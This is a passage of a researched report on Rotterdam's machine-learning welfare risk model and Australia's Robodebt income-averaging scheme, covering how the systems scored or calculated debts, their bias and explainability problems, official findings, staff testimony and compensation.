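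The city withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the web file containing the charts also held the real records behind them, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. They kept it for their analysis and planned to delete it after publication. The records did not show which investigations had found something wrong, so the journalists could measure who received high scores but not whether those people broke the rules more often.

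They ran two kinds of test. In the first, they compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. In the second, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women scored on average about 0.01 higher than men in the first test and almost 0.02 higher in the second. Being a woman raised the score, but other characteristics more common among women partly offset this. On artificial data resembling the real records, the model flagged men slightly more often in the first test, but the second still showed a penalty for women.

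A woman who asks whether her gender counted against her needs the second kind of comparison, made on her own record. The averages cannot show whether it did, because the trees may apply different tests to men and women, and being a woman may lower the score for some people.

The language variables cause a different problem because the effect of language is spread across about 20 of them, mostly concerning Dutch. When only the variable for the Dutch language requirement changed, people who had not passed were a little over 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people who had passed two years earlier. When the journalists changed all the proficiency variables together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. A list of the most important variables might split poor Dutch into several small entries, or omit it because no single entry was large enough.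 The combined effect would matter to an official reading that list because language can stand in for ethnic origin.

The journalists also tested the model on invented people. In the WIRED article, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th of 30,000. A higher number meant a higher risk, and places above 27,000 could lead to an investigation. The journalists then changed his record step by step.

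| Change to the record | Places closer to an investigation |
|---|---|
| Female | 4,542 |
| Two children | 2,134 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 |

These changes add up to a rank of 28,717, high enough for an investigation. As with Anna's flatmate, each number depends on the changes made before it, so the numbers are not fixed like points on a scorecard. If the unpaid bills had come first, the figure for every step would probably have been different.

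Pepita Ceelie, a Rotterdam resident whom the model selected in 2021, tried the reconstruction. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), also from WIRED, describes how she replaced the details of an average person with her own. The score started at 0.3483 and rose to 0.4174 when she entered that she had no plan for finding work. It fell to 0.3891 when she entered that she had lived in her home for 20 years. Changing the gender to female raised it from just above 0.4 to 0.5123. After she added her adult son and her divorce, it was 0.643.

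The city may have given her a different score, because any details she did not enter stayed at their average values. She still learned more from this score about why she was selected than she would have from an invitation to a re-examination. None of the details that raised her score was against the rules. The investigators had asked her about €150 that her brother had sent for her sixtieth birthday. They closed the case after more than five months, having found no wrongdoing.

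### How well it found unlawful benefits

The city tested the model in practice between March and June 2017. Investigators examined 151 people picked at random from the 1,000 recipients with the highest scores and 101 picked at random from all recipients.

| | High scores | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money reclaimed | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| Either or both | 40.4% | 30.7% |
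| Average age | 34.7 | 47.4 |
| Shared living costs with housemates | 56.2% | 15.8% |
| Investigated before | 100% | 30.6% |

The project team concluded that the model worked, but the difference in the combined rate could easily be due to chance. If the model were no better than random selection, a gap at least this large would still appear about 13 percent of the time. The difference in ended benefits was much less likely to be due to chance.

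Before the test began, 8 percent of the people with high scores had left welfare for work or study, compared with 3 percent of the random group. The team suspected that the model was also unintentionally predicting who was about to find a job. Some of the benefits that ended during the test may also have ended because people found work. The team pointed out that people about to find a job should be encouraged rather than approached with suspicion, but a consultant who receives only a name cannot tell who they are.

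According to later internal documents, the model was 50 percent more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the city's figure is right. About 21 percent of randomly selected recipients turned out to have received something unlawfully, so a 50 percent improvement would raise that to roughly 32 percent of the people flagged. The city would find 50 percent more cases with the same staff, but about two out of three people it called in would have done nothing wrong.

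Young people's scores had an especially weak basis. Age was by far the most important variable, and younger people scored higher, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. It would have been true to tell a consultant that a 24-year-old ranked so high because of her age, but the city had little evidence that young recipients were more likely to break the rules.

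### What the consultants were told

During the 2017 test, the project team mixed the two groups and did not tell the investigators who had a high score, so that this would not influence them. The city has not said whether its consultants saw the scores during the years of regular use. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a written answer to a councillor, the city executive said the income consultant followed the same re-examination procedure whether the model or a random draw had selected the person, and always checked whether the benefit still fitted the recipient's situation.

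If that is accurate, the grounds for selection played no part in the conversation. Even a consultant who saw the score would have seen only a single number, because the model did not produce reasons that the city could have passed on.

Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, told the journalists that human consultants always assessed the people with high scores and decided whether to take away their benefits. This answers the objection that a computer stopped people's benefits. But the consultants assessed people only after they had been selected and did not test how the selection worked, so they were unlikely to notice that a language code had no known meaning or that favourable comments might be raising scores.

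The executive also maintained that a re-examination was not a fraud investigation, which social investigators opened only after a concrete signal or report and without ever using the algorithm. According to Lighthouse Reports, however, some people the model selected only had to show documents, while others faced intensive investigations with home visits. Both accounts could be true if a re-examination turned up something that then served as the concrete signal, in which case the process would still have started with the model's score.

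An independent committee convened by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, considered the formal distinction correct but thought that an invitation could still feel like an accusation. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the committee accepted risk profiling under strict conditions but rejected Rotterdam's type of model because the city could not meaningfully explain its selections. In the committee's view, the city could at best say how many of the model's trees had selected a person because of age and how many because of living arrangement. With a simple profile, the committee noted, an official can say that the person is between two given ages and lives in a certain type of household.

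Even the example of a bad explanation, in which trees vote on a person, is simpler than how the model works. Each boosted tree adds a number to the score, and the answer to a question about age may change which question comes next. The committee concluded that recipients could not in practice object to such a selection. It advised municipalities to use simpler methods, and Amsterdam has tried to build an explainable model of its own. The committee recognised that even with a simpler method, an official must still be able to say why a profile uses certain characteristics and cut-offs.

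### The Court of Audit's findings

Two years earlier, the city's own auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had found in *gekleurde technologie* (2021) that responsibility for the welfare algorithm was badly organised. Developers and users did not coordinate enough across the city, and no one had final responsibility for algorithms. Nobody could trace the city's choices on ethical questions. Recipients could not get a clear view of the algorithm's role in their invitation. The auditors also warned that a variable such as low literacy could bias the results, and that the city had taken too few precautions against this.

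The Court of Audit added that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods. The 2017 test had compared an early version of the welfare model with older methods.

Rotterdam defended itself partly with an internal audit it had commissioned before the Court of Audit's investigation. That audit found that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias, for example by leaving out nationality. But it too concluded that transparency and communication needed attention, as the government told members of parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021). The city also said that the model estimated a risk and did not detect fraud. That description is fair, and it is a good reason to tell recipients that being selected is not evidence against them.

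The city accepted all six of the Court of Audit's recommendations and stopped using the model later in 2021. It then selected people at random while it worked on a successor meant to be easy to explain. By June 2023 it had paused that project. A second report by the Court of Audit was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

### Systems that came from elsewhere

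Rotterdam owned its model after 2018 and employed people who could retrain it, but they depended on work that others had not documented. During the project, the team discovered that nobody knew how colleagues had designed some of the data files on benefits and fraud, or exactly how to interpret them. The department also based its management information on these files. The team had the data supply rebuilt, but the unexplained language code was still there years later.

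Municipalities that bought a finished system could be in a weaker position to explain its flags. Officials in Walcheren, in the southwest of the Netherlands, found in 2020 that they did not know how their system worked, according to *The Fraud-Detection Business Has a Dirty Secret* (2023), WIRED's article on the companies that sell such software. An official there would have had to ask the supplier before telling a recipient the reason for a flag. The national government knew little about the market. In 2021 a minister could not tell the Tweede Kamer whether other municipalities used Totta Data Lab, one of the Dutch suppliers the journalists investigated.

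Most municipalities with a fraud score used the *fraudescorekaart* (fraud scorecard), which was far simpler than Rotterdam's model. It was a spreadsheet with a small program, which UWV made available more than twenty years ago. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that over a hundred municipalities had used it. The scorecard raised or lowered a person's score for characteristics such as working as a taxi driver, having a certain level of education or living in a low-income neighbourhood. In some places, a high score meant frequent checks and unannounced home visits.

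As with Toeslagen's scorecards, an official using the fraud scorecard's spreadsheet could see which answers had produced a high score, but not why a taxi driver, for instance, should count as a risk. Lighthouse Reports found no scientific evidence behind the indicators or their weights, and nobody outside had validated the calculations. Some indicators, such as "risk neighbourhood", were matters of opinion. Rotterdam, by contrast, had tested its model against real cases but could not readily explain a score.

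UWV's scorecard went out of use nationally in 2020. Internal emails show that officials worried about how it would look after the childcare benefits scandal. A group of five municipalities near Utrecht kept using the same calculation in a separate program, DPS-Matrix. Four municipalities promised to stop after the journalists contacted them.

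## How Robodebt calculated debts by averaging income

Robodebt's calculation was far simpler than Rotterdam's model. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, used income averaging to work out how much benefit a person should have received and reclaimed anything it had paid above that amount.

### Fortnightly benefits and yearly tax records

People on income support in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and Centrelink pays them less once those earnings pass a certain amount. Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement depends on income in that fortnight. Someone who loses a job in March can therefore get help in March, however much they earned the previous year.

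The tax office collects its figures by the year. Employers reported how much they had paid each worker and over what period, but they could simply give the whole financial year, from July to June, as the period. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its report on six people involved in the scheme, sets out how the department turned these figures into debts. In simplified form, the calculation had two steps:

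Averaged income = income on the tax record ÷ fortnights in the employment period

Overpayment in a fortnight = benefit paid − benefit payable on the averaged income

The department applied the second step to each fortnight on benefits and added up the results.

Suppose a woman works full time from July to December for A$2,000 a fortnight, then leaves her job to study. From January to June she earns nothing and claims a benefit. Under simplified benefit rules, the full payment is A$500 a fortnight, and each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight reduces it by 50 cents.

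| Per fortnight | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$500 |
| Benefit payable on averaged income | No claim | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

A fortnightly income of A$1,000 is A$900 above the free amount, so it cuts the payment by A$450. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment is A$5,850, and a 10 percent penalty raises the debt to A$6,435. The woman owes nothing, because her reports to Centrelink were correct and she earned the A$26,000 that appears only on her tax record before she claimed.

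If her employer had given July to December as the period, the department would have divided the A$26,000 by 13 fortnights. The average would have been A$2,000 in fortnights when she received no benefit, so the department would have calculated no debt instead of A$6,435.

Deanna Amato, who later challenged her debt in court, had a similar year. She told the Royal Commission that she had worked full time for the first six months and then claimed Austudy, a student payment. The department had averaged her earnings over all twelve months.

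Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount in every fortnight of the stated period, but few recipients did. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, reported in an article on Austaxpolicy that among young people on benefits who had earnings, less than 3 percent had a stable income over the financial year. The share was about 5 percent among people on Austudy or Newstart, the unemployment payment, and between 5 and 10 percent among recipients of parenting payments. More than 80 percent of those whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight. Some of these people had been overpaid, but averaging could not establish by how much.

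### What the department stopped doing

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), identifies five ways Robodebt differed from that practice.

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tax data | A reason to review a file | The primary source on income, enough to raise a debt without confirmation |
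| Finding the facts | Compliance officers checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, questioned the employer | The recipient had to disprove the figure or face a debt and a possible 10 percent penalty |
| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient supplied no other information that the department accepted |
| Staff | Handled each review | Meant to be absent from most cases |
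| Years covered | One at a time | Several at once, going back about five years |

Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about fourteen times as many per year. The Royal Commission pointed out that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money overpaid in those years.

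The department could lawfully charge the penalty, which it called a "recovery fee", only if an official concluded that the recipient had failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for charging it. Later legal advice inside the government seemed to be based on the assumption that a debt produced by averaging also proved the failure to report. In the invented example, the department would have charged the student A$585 for not reporting income she did not have.

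### From the pilot to November 2019

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the start of the pilot to April 2015. Services Australia's staff guidance on the Royal Commission lists four later versions. The first of these, the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, was named after "pay as you go", the system through which employers withhold income tax.

| Period | Version | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
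| 2015–2016 | Pilot and PAYG Manual Intervention Process | Staff handled the cases but could raise a debt on tax data if the person did not respond |
| From July 2016 | Online Compliance Intervention | Recipients answered through an online portal, at first in a limited release |
| Until late 2019 | Employment Income Confirmation, then Check and Update Past Income | Revised processes that still used averaging |

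The main problem was already visible in the pilot, where only about 40 percent of the people contacted responded. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the pilot's results implied that 60 percent of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averages. The department fully rolled out the portal in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot, and went from about 1,000 recipients in the last part of the trial release to 20,000 notifications a week.

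By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online process, although officials defended it as a last resort for people who did not provide better information. The department paused the process that month to fix some of the problems and later resumed it. The portal worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, which undermined the savings expected from automation.

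In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the stated period. On 19 November the minister announced an end to debts based solely on averaging.

### What the letters and the portal showed

The first letter described the discrepancy and directed people to the portal, which showed an employer's name, an amount and the period the employer had given. The student in the example would have seen, correctly, that she had earned A$26,000 in the financial year, and she might well have confirmed it. The portal included no warning that the department would then spread the money over the months when she was studying.

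A useful warning would have told her that her benefit depended on when she had earned the money. She could then have entered her last day at work or looked for her payslips. The debt notice did not explain the calculation either. To find the mistake, she needed to see the averaged A$1,000 next to the zero she had reported for each fortnight from January.

The department wanted people to respond online because the expected savings depended on it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* reports that staff who designed the letters had studied "behavioural insights", research on what prompts people to act, and deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number. The wording ("You need to tell us") implied a legal duty to reply, but the letters did not invoke any of the department's powers to demand information.

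Even people who understood the letter could have trouble answering it. At the start of the scheme, the department's website advised recipients to keep payslips for only six months, yet the debts could go back five years, and some employers had closed. The portal sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it counted the same earnings twice. The designers had not tested the screens on users.

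Other people never saw the letter because the department sent it to an old address or an online account they had stopped checking. The department treated their silence like a refusal to provide information, and some first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The department was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the markers identifying them on file were applied inconsistently and often lapsed.

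People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department automatically began to withhold part of their payments. It could also take money from former recipients' tax refunds and bank accounts.

### The legal advice of 2014

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, warned about averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014 its in-house lawyers advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Separate policy advice added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The lawyers were cautious, but when the Department of Human Services put the proposal to ministers in February 2015, it told them the scheme would need a change in the law.

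Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed on 20 February that the two departments should develop the proposal and the necessary legislation. By 3 March officials had drafted a version for Cabinet that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no legislation was required and that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

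The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had fundamentally changed in those weeks. The plan still included 866,857 reviews, and the estimated savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Without averaging, compliance officers would have had to investigate each case, and the department could not have reviewed nearly as many. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes this finding at length.

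The 2014 advice could still have stopped the scheme in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who examines how government agencies behave, opened an investigation. The Department of Social Services got new advice from one of its own lawyers, who considered averaging acceptable as a last resort but cited no statute or case. The department gave the Ombudsman the new advice and initially withheld the 2014 advice.

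When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over with a false explanation. They said the process had since changed to let recipients correct the tax data, and that this removed the legal problem. In fact, the original plan had already included that opportunity. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

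### Findings against officials

A public service taskforce reported in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The taskforce attributed 12 of the breaches to Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, and 13 to her successor, Renée Leon. Four officials who still worked for the government received sanctions, including fines, reprimands and demotions. There was no procedure for punishing those who had left.

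The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 to take no action. An inspector found that the anti-corruption commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest in that decision, and after an independent review the agency opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026 it concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

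The anti-corruption commission found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission's criticism of how Morrison took the proposal to Cabinet still stands, because a minister can fail to make an obvious inquiry without acting corruptly. The finding about Withnell complicates the earlier account, because if he succeeded in misleading his colleagues in the other department, some of them may really have believed that averaging had been dropped.

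Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made during its investigation.

### Refunds and compensation

According to Beach's 2026 judgment, the government raised at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government refunded payments on these debts and cancelled the unpaid balances after its lawyers advised in May 2020 that it would lose part of a class action.

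The first settlement of that class action, in 2021, added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published documents that gave the claimants grounds to argue that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties agreed on a second settlement in 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026 without having to rule on that claim.

| Second settlement | Maximum |
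|---|---|
| Compensation | A$475 million |
| Administration | A$60 million |
| Legal costs | A$13.5 million |
| Total | A$548.5 million |

The compensation also has to cover A$35 million for the company that financed the litigation. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people have registered, so the average payment could be at most around A$3,500 before interest.

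People who repaid an averaged debt can generally receive a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. People who repaid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment and receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Where a Robodebt partly caused someone's death, that person's partner and close relatives can claim if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. People receive nothing if they answered the first letter with their own income details and the department then calculated their debts from those details.

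The fixed payments are expected from October 2026 to March 2027, and the individual ones are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026). The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to about that amount, which suggests that most of the cost is money the government had no lawful basis to demand.

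## What Centrelink staff could and could not explain about Robodebt debts

The debt notices did not show how the department had averaged a person's income, so anyone who wanted to know where the figure came from had to ask Centrelink. Many could not get a clear answer and turned to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office received 1,563 approaches about Centrelink in January 2017, up from 835 the previous July (Glenn, 2017). *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, the report by acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn, follows nine complainants through their calls, office visits and attempts to use the online portal.

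### Who took the questions

Before 2015, a compliance officer worked out each debt and could explain it. The officer collected payslips or payroll records and typed each fortnight's earnings into Multical, a debt calculation program. Taren Preston, a social worker at the department from 2005 to 2019, told the Royal Commission that compliance officers used to take extreme care to get every dollar and cent right (The QLDR, *‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts*).

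In July 2015 the department gave its officers 100,000 cases under new rules. The officers still did the calculations themselves but no longer asked employers for records. Everyone who replied spoke to an officer who could enter corrections. A year later, the online system replaced that conversation for most people. Compliance officers then dealt mainly with entries the system had rejected and with people who reached their helpline.

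The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the earlier yearly number. Even if only a small share of the people reviewed had questions, Centrelink would have received a great many calls.

| Staff | Training | Their task | What they could do about a debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officers | Detailed training plans for the online system | Help people complete the review and examine disputed entries | Assess evidence and recalculate |
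| Call-centre and counter staff | Internal messages with little detail about the process | Answer general questions and direct people to the portal | Take documents and refer people to compliance staff |
| Authorised review officers | None on averaged debts, according to one of them | Reconsider a decision when someone asked for an internal review | Confirm, change or cancel it |

The department's letters left out the compliance helpline number until 20 January 2017, so many people called the general lines, where staff had less training. An internal message of September 2016 told these staff that the portal was the preferred method and that they should refer anyone in difficulty to the helpline. But many customer records carried the note "if customer contacts please refer them to their online account". Glenn thought this note might have led staff to send people online without considering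 their circumstances.

One of his complainants, Mr R, believed that Centrelink had counted one employer as two. By his account, the employee who took his call recognised the problem with the names but told him to verify them himself on the portal. When he asked whether he could get help at an office, the employee said that he could not have an appointment and that staff there would direct him to a computer to use unassisted. A week later someone entered his details for him over the phone, and he turned out to have no debt.

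Glenn found that the instructions for general staff lacked the visual and procedural detail that would have helped them understand what callers were experiencing. The department did not at first deliver the tutorials and illustrated guides it had planned. Case studies presented to the Royal Commission described staff who refused to help with inquiries and told people to borrow money or use a credit card to pay, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt victims told to borrow to pay* (2022).

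The department also hired short-term employees to cope with the demand, but they lacked the necessary expertise, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's summary of the commission's findings. Centrelink was using more labour-hire workers, who work in its call centres but are employed by outside companies. InDaily (2020) reports that the Community and Public Sector Union linked this increase to a 2015–16 budget decision that capped public service numbers. One company, Datacom Connect, had a two-year contract worth more than A$120 million. These contracts were not specific to Robodebt, so their value does not show how many questions about averaged debts went to contractors.

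### Staff who did not understand the calculation

Mr J received a debt of A$92.28 and called about it on 5 December 2016. An employee looked into the case and told him that there seemed to be an error in the calculation and that he did not need to do anything. He called the compliance helpline later that day to make sure, but after 20 minutes the person there could not confirm it. Two days later a letter told him to pay by 22 December. He called the compliance team again, and after half an hour an employee suggested that he visit a service centre to get his login details for the government's online portal. He tried to resolve the matter online, but the system kept crashing.

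The debt disappeared once Mr J told the department what he had earned. The department refused him compensation because he had lost no money, but conceded that "various service officers" could not explain the debt and that this indicated "a knowledge gap". Two of his calls were to compliance staff, so the gap extended to employees with specialist training. Lack of time probably does not explain it, since his first call lasted more than 47 minutes, including time on hold.

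Some of the explanations staff gave were wrong. The Senate committee's 2022 report, excerpted in barnoldlaw's *Robodebt* (2022), quotes a recipient whom staff had told by phone, "Your circumstances have changed." The recipient's circumstances had not changed, and the recipient asked, "How do you fight that?" Other people told Glenn that staff would accept only payslips, although the department had always accepted bank statements when nothing better was available. Mr S, a casual security guard, said he was told he needed payslips from an employer that had gone out of business.

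### Staff who had no fortnightly evidence

A Centrelink employee could fully understand income averaging and still have no evidence that a person owed anything. In 2014–15 Ms D worked casually for three employers while receiving varying amounts of unemployment benefit. She accepted the tax office's income figure online, so the system averaged it over her period of employment and calculated a debt of A$2,203. A compliance officer phoned her on 31 October 2016 to explain the debt, and the department later told Glenn that it had explained it adequately.

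That explanation of the arithmetic was correct, but the officer had no record of her earnings for each fortnight. When a specialist recalculated the debt from her payslips, it fell to A$332. A review officer agreed with the new figure, but the woman still did not understand why it had changed.

In Ms H's case, the missing evidence was in Centrelink's own files. She had left a job in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there for the whole financial year. In December 2016, a compliance officer told her that without payslips and a separation certificate there was "nothing (she) can do", and that contacting the former employer was her responsibility. Centrelink had already contacted that employer in December 2010 and confirmed the date she left, but staff at first did not check that record. Her debt was A$5,875 until a manual reassessment in January 2017 reduced it to zero.

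For seven of the nine complainants, Glenn gives both the original debt and the amount left after they or the department supplied better information.

| Complainant | Original debt (A$) | Later debt (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ms H | 5,875 | 0 |
| Ms C | 4,386 | 508 |
| Mr S | 3,777 | 0 |
| Ms G | 2,914 | 610 |
| Ms D | 2,203 | 332 |
| Ms B | 1,442 | 268 |
| Mr J | 92 | 0 |

Together, these debts fell from about A$20,700 to A$1,700. Glenn chose the cases to illustrate problems, so other debts may have been less inflated. Four of the seven people still owed something, so the tax data could reveal a real overpayment even when the averaged figure was several times too high.

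The officials who reconsidered such debts had the same difficulty. Luke Baker, an authorised review officer between 2014 and 2017, told the Royal Commission that files used to contain an explanation from the debt team but did not under Robodebt. He saw "no rationale" for the debts and said the way they arose "seemed bizarre or magical", according to InDaily's *Centrelink robodebt decisions ‘bizarre, magical’* (2023). He also said nobody had trained staff to review decisions based on averaging.

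The department's operational guidelines contained a good explanation of how income averaging could go wrong. They allowed officers to average income only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual amounts, and warned that for someone who had worked only part of a year, "averaging over 12 months will not result in a correct result". An officer who knew these guidelines could have told a caller why the debt might be wrong, but under the new process could not ask the employer for the records that would show whether it was.

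### Staff who knew the debts were wrong

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, understood the problem months before the online system started. The exhibits listed in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2* (2022) include emails from January 2016 about her concerns. A year later the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff that the department had made "no changes to how we assess income or calculate and recover debt", which Taylor knew from her own work was wrong.

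Taylor wrote back in February 2017 that Campbell was "being misled", The Canberra Times reports. Senior officials met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. The department also drafted a written reply and later updated it, according to document titles in another exhibit list from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Taylor retired that July, convinced nothing would change, and the scheme continued for more than two years. The Royal Commission concluded that she had been "absolutely correct in the points she made", according to the Goulburn Post.

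A customer service employee who testified as "Ms Smith" had worked for Centrelink for more than 20 years. After helping several distressed customers, she told senior management that the process might be generating incorrect debts. The department gave her a formal caution and barred her from serving people with debt-related issues, InDaily reports. Baker said that whenever he and his colleagues raised concerns, they were told "the system was working as intended".

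Some managers had reservations too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) says that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, objected in 2014 to putting the proposal forward without testing. Karen Harfield, a senior compliance manager, was asked at a hearing whether she had become aware that the department was miscalculating many people's entitlements because it took no reasonable steps to investigate. She did not dispute this, but added that recipients had also failed to supply information. The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022) reports that she had discussed the scheme's problems with "maybe a dozen or more" directors. But in an email to a superior, she wrote that the method of assessing employment income had not changed.

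Melissa Donnelly, national secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union, told The Canberra Times that staff had warned their supervisors and senior leaders, who ignored or silenced them and in some cases threatened them. A union has an interest in defending its members, but the testimony of Taylor, Baker and Ms Smith supports much of her account. Johnson (2023) reports that frontline staff went further in anonymous submissions to the Royal Commission, saying that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These submissions came years after the scheme collapsed, so hindsight may have influenced them. Taylor's emails are stronger evidence of what staff understood at the time, because she wrote them while the department was still defending the scheme.

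Staff also had to deal with the distress the debts caused. Riotact reports that Preston said she had spoken in a single day to ten people who were contemplating suicide because of a Robodebt notice. She testified that when staff raised such effects with senior employees, the answer was "so sad, too bad". Baker described frustration and grief among colleagues who thought, from common sense, that the computer's figures were wrong.

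Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer, alleges in the Federal Court that the department mistreated her after she objected to averaging and took part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

### The department's defence and the Ombudsman's findings

The claim that nothing had changed was partly true. The department told Glenn that it had averaged incomes since the early 1980s, and he was satisfied that the department still matched its records with tax data in the same way. But Campbell's message did not mention that averaging had changed from a last resort to a routine step. Because of that change, compliance officers could no longer defend many of the debts.

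The department also pointed out that complaints amounted to less than 1 percent of the letters it had sent. It did not count reassessments as complaints, though many people had their debts corrected that way. Apparently it also did not count an email in which Ms C told the social services minister that she had lost a job because of stress over her debt and was having suicidal thoughts.

In his report, Glenn criticised the letters, the portal and the training, but was more favourable about the calculation. He was satisfied that the system could calculate a debt accurately if people supplied complete information, and that its debts were accurate "based on the information which is available". This did not establish that an averaged debt matched what a person owed. The department admitted it had never modelled how often averaging produced debts that were too high or too low, and Glenn recommended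 that it consider how to reduce the risk of recovering too much.

He also found it reassuring that about 20 percent of people who received a letter had no debt after giving an explanation, roughly the same share as under the manual process. Critics had called this figure an error rate, which he considered incorrect. It was a poor measure of error, but partly because it missed many mistakes. It would not have included Ms D, who still owed A$332 after 85 percent of her original debt was removed. It also left out people who never saw the letter and received an averaged debt without giving any explanation.

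The two groups also differed because the manual reviews had covered only the highest-risk discrepancies and the online system took the rest. Glenn noted that the remaining cases might include a greater proportion of discrepancies that were not debts. If so, the share of people found to have no debt should have risen. It did not, and one possible reason is that the new system was raising debts in cases that a compliance officer would have closed.

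The Royal Commission later found that averaging was neither accurate nor lawful, which undercut these favourable findings. Glenn testified that he had doubted the scheme's legality, but that his team "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". InDaily reports that he decided not to refer the question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and that he would have decided differently had he known what he learned later. The department had withheld documents from him. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agency heads and staff have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with the agency under investigation.

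### How the explanations changed

The department began to change its letters and portal while Glenn was still investigating. The letters of 20 January 2017 gave the helpline number in bold on the first page, but the February version moved it to the back page in ordinary type. The department tested a redesigned portal with 26 customers and added clearer help texts. It also let people enter their after-tax pay from bank statements, which the portal converted to pay before tax. Compliance officers took over more cases, including those where someone disputed the employer, the dates or the amount.

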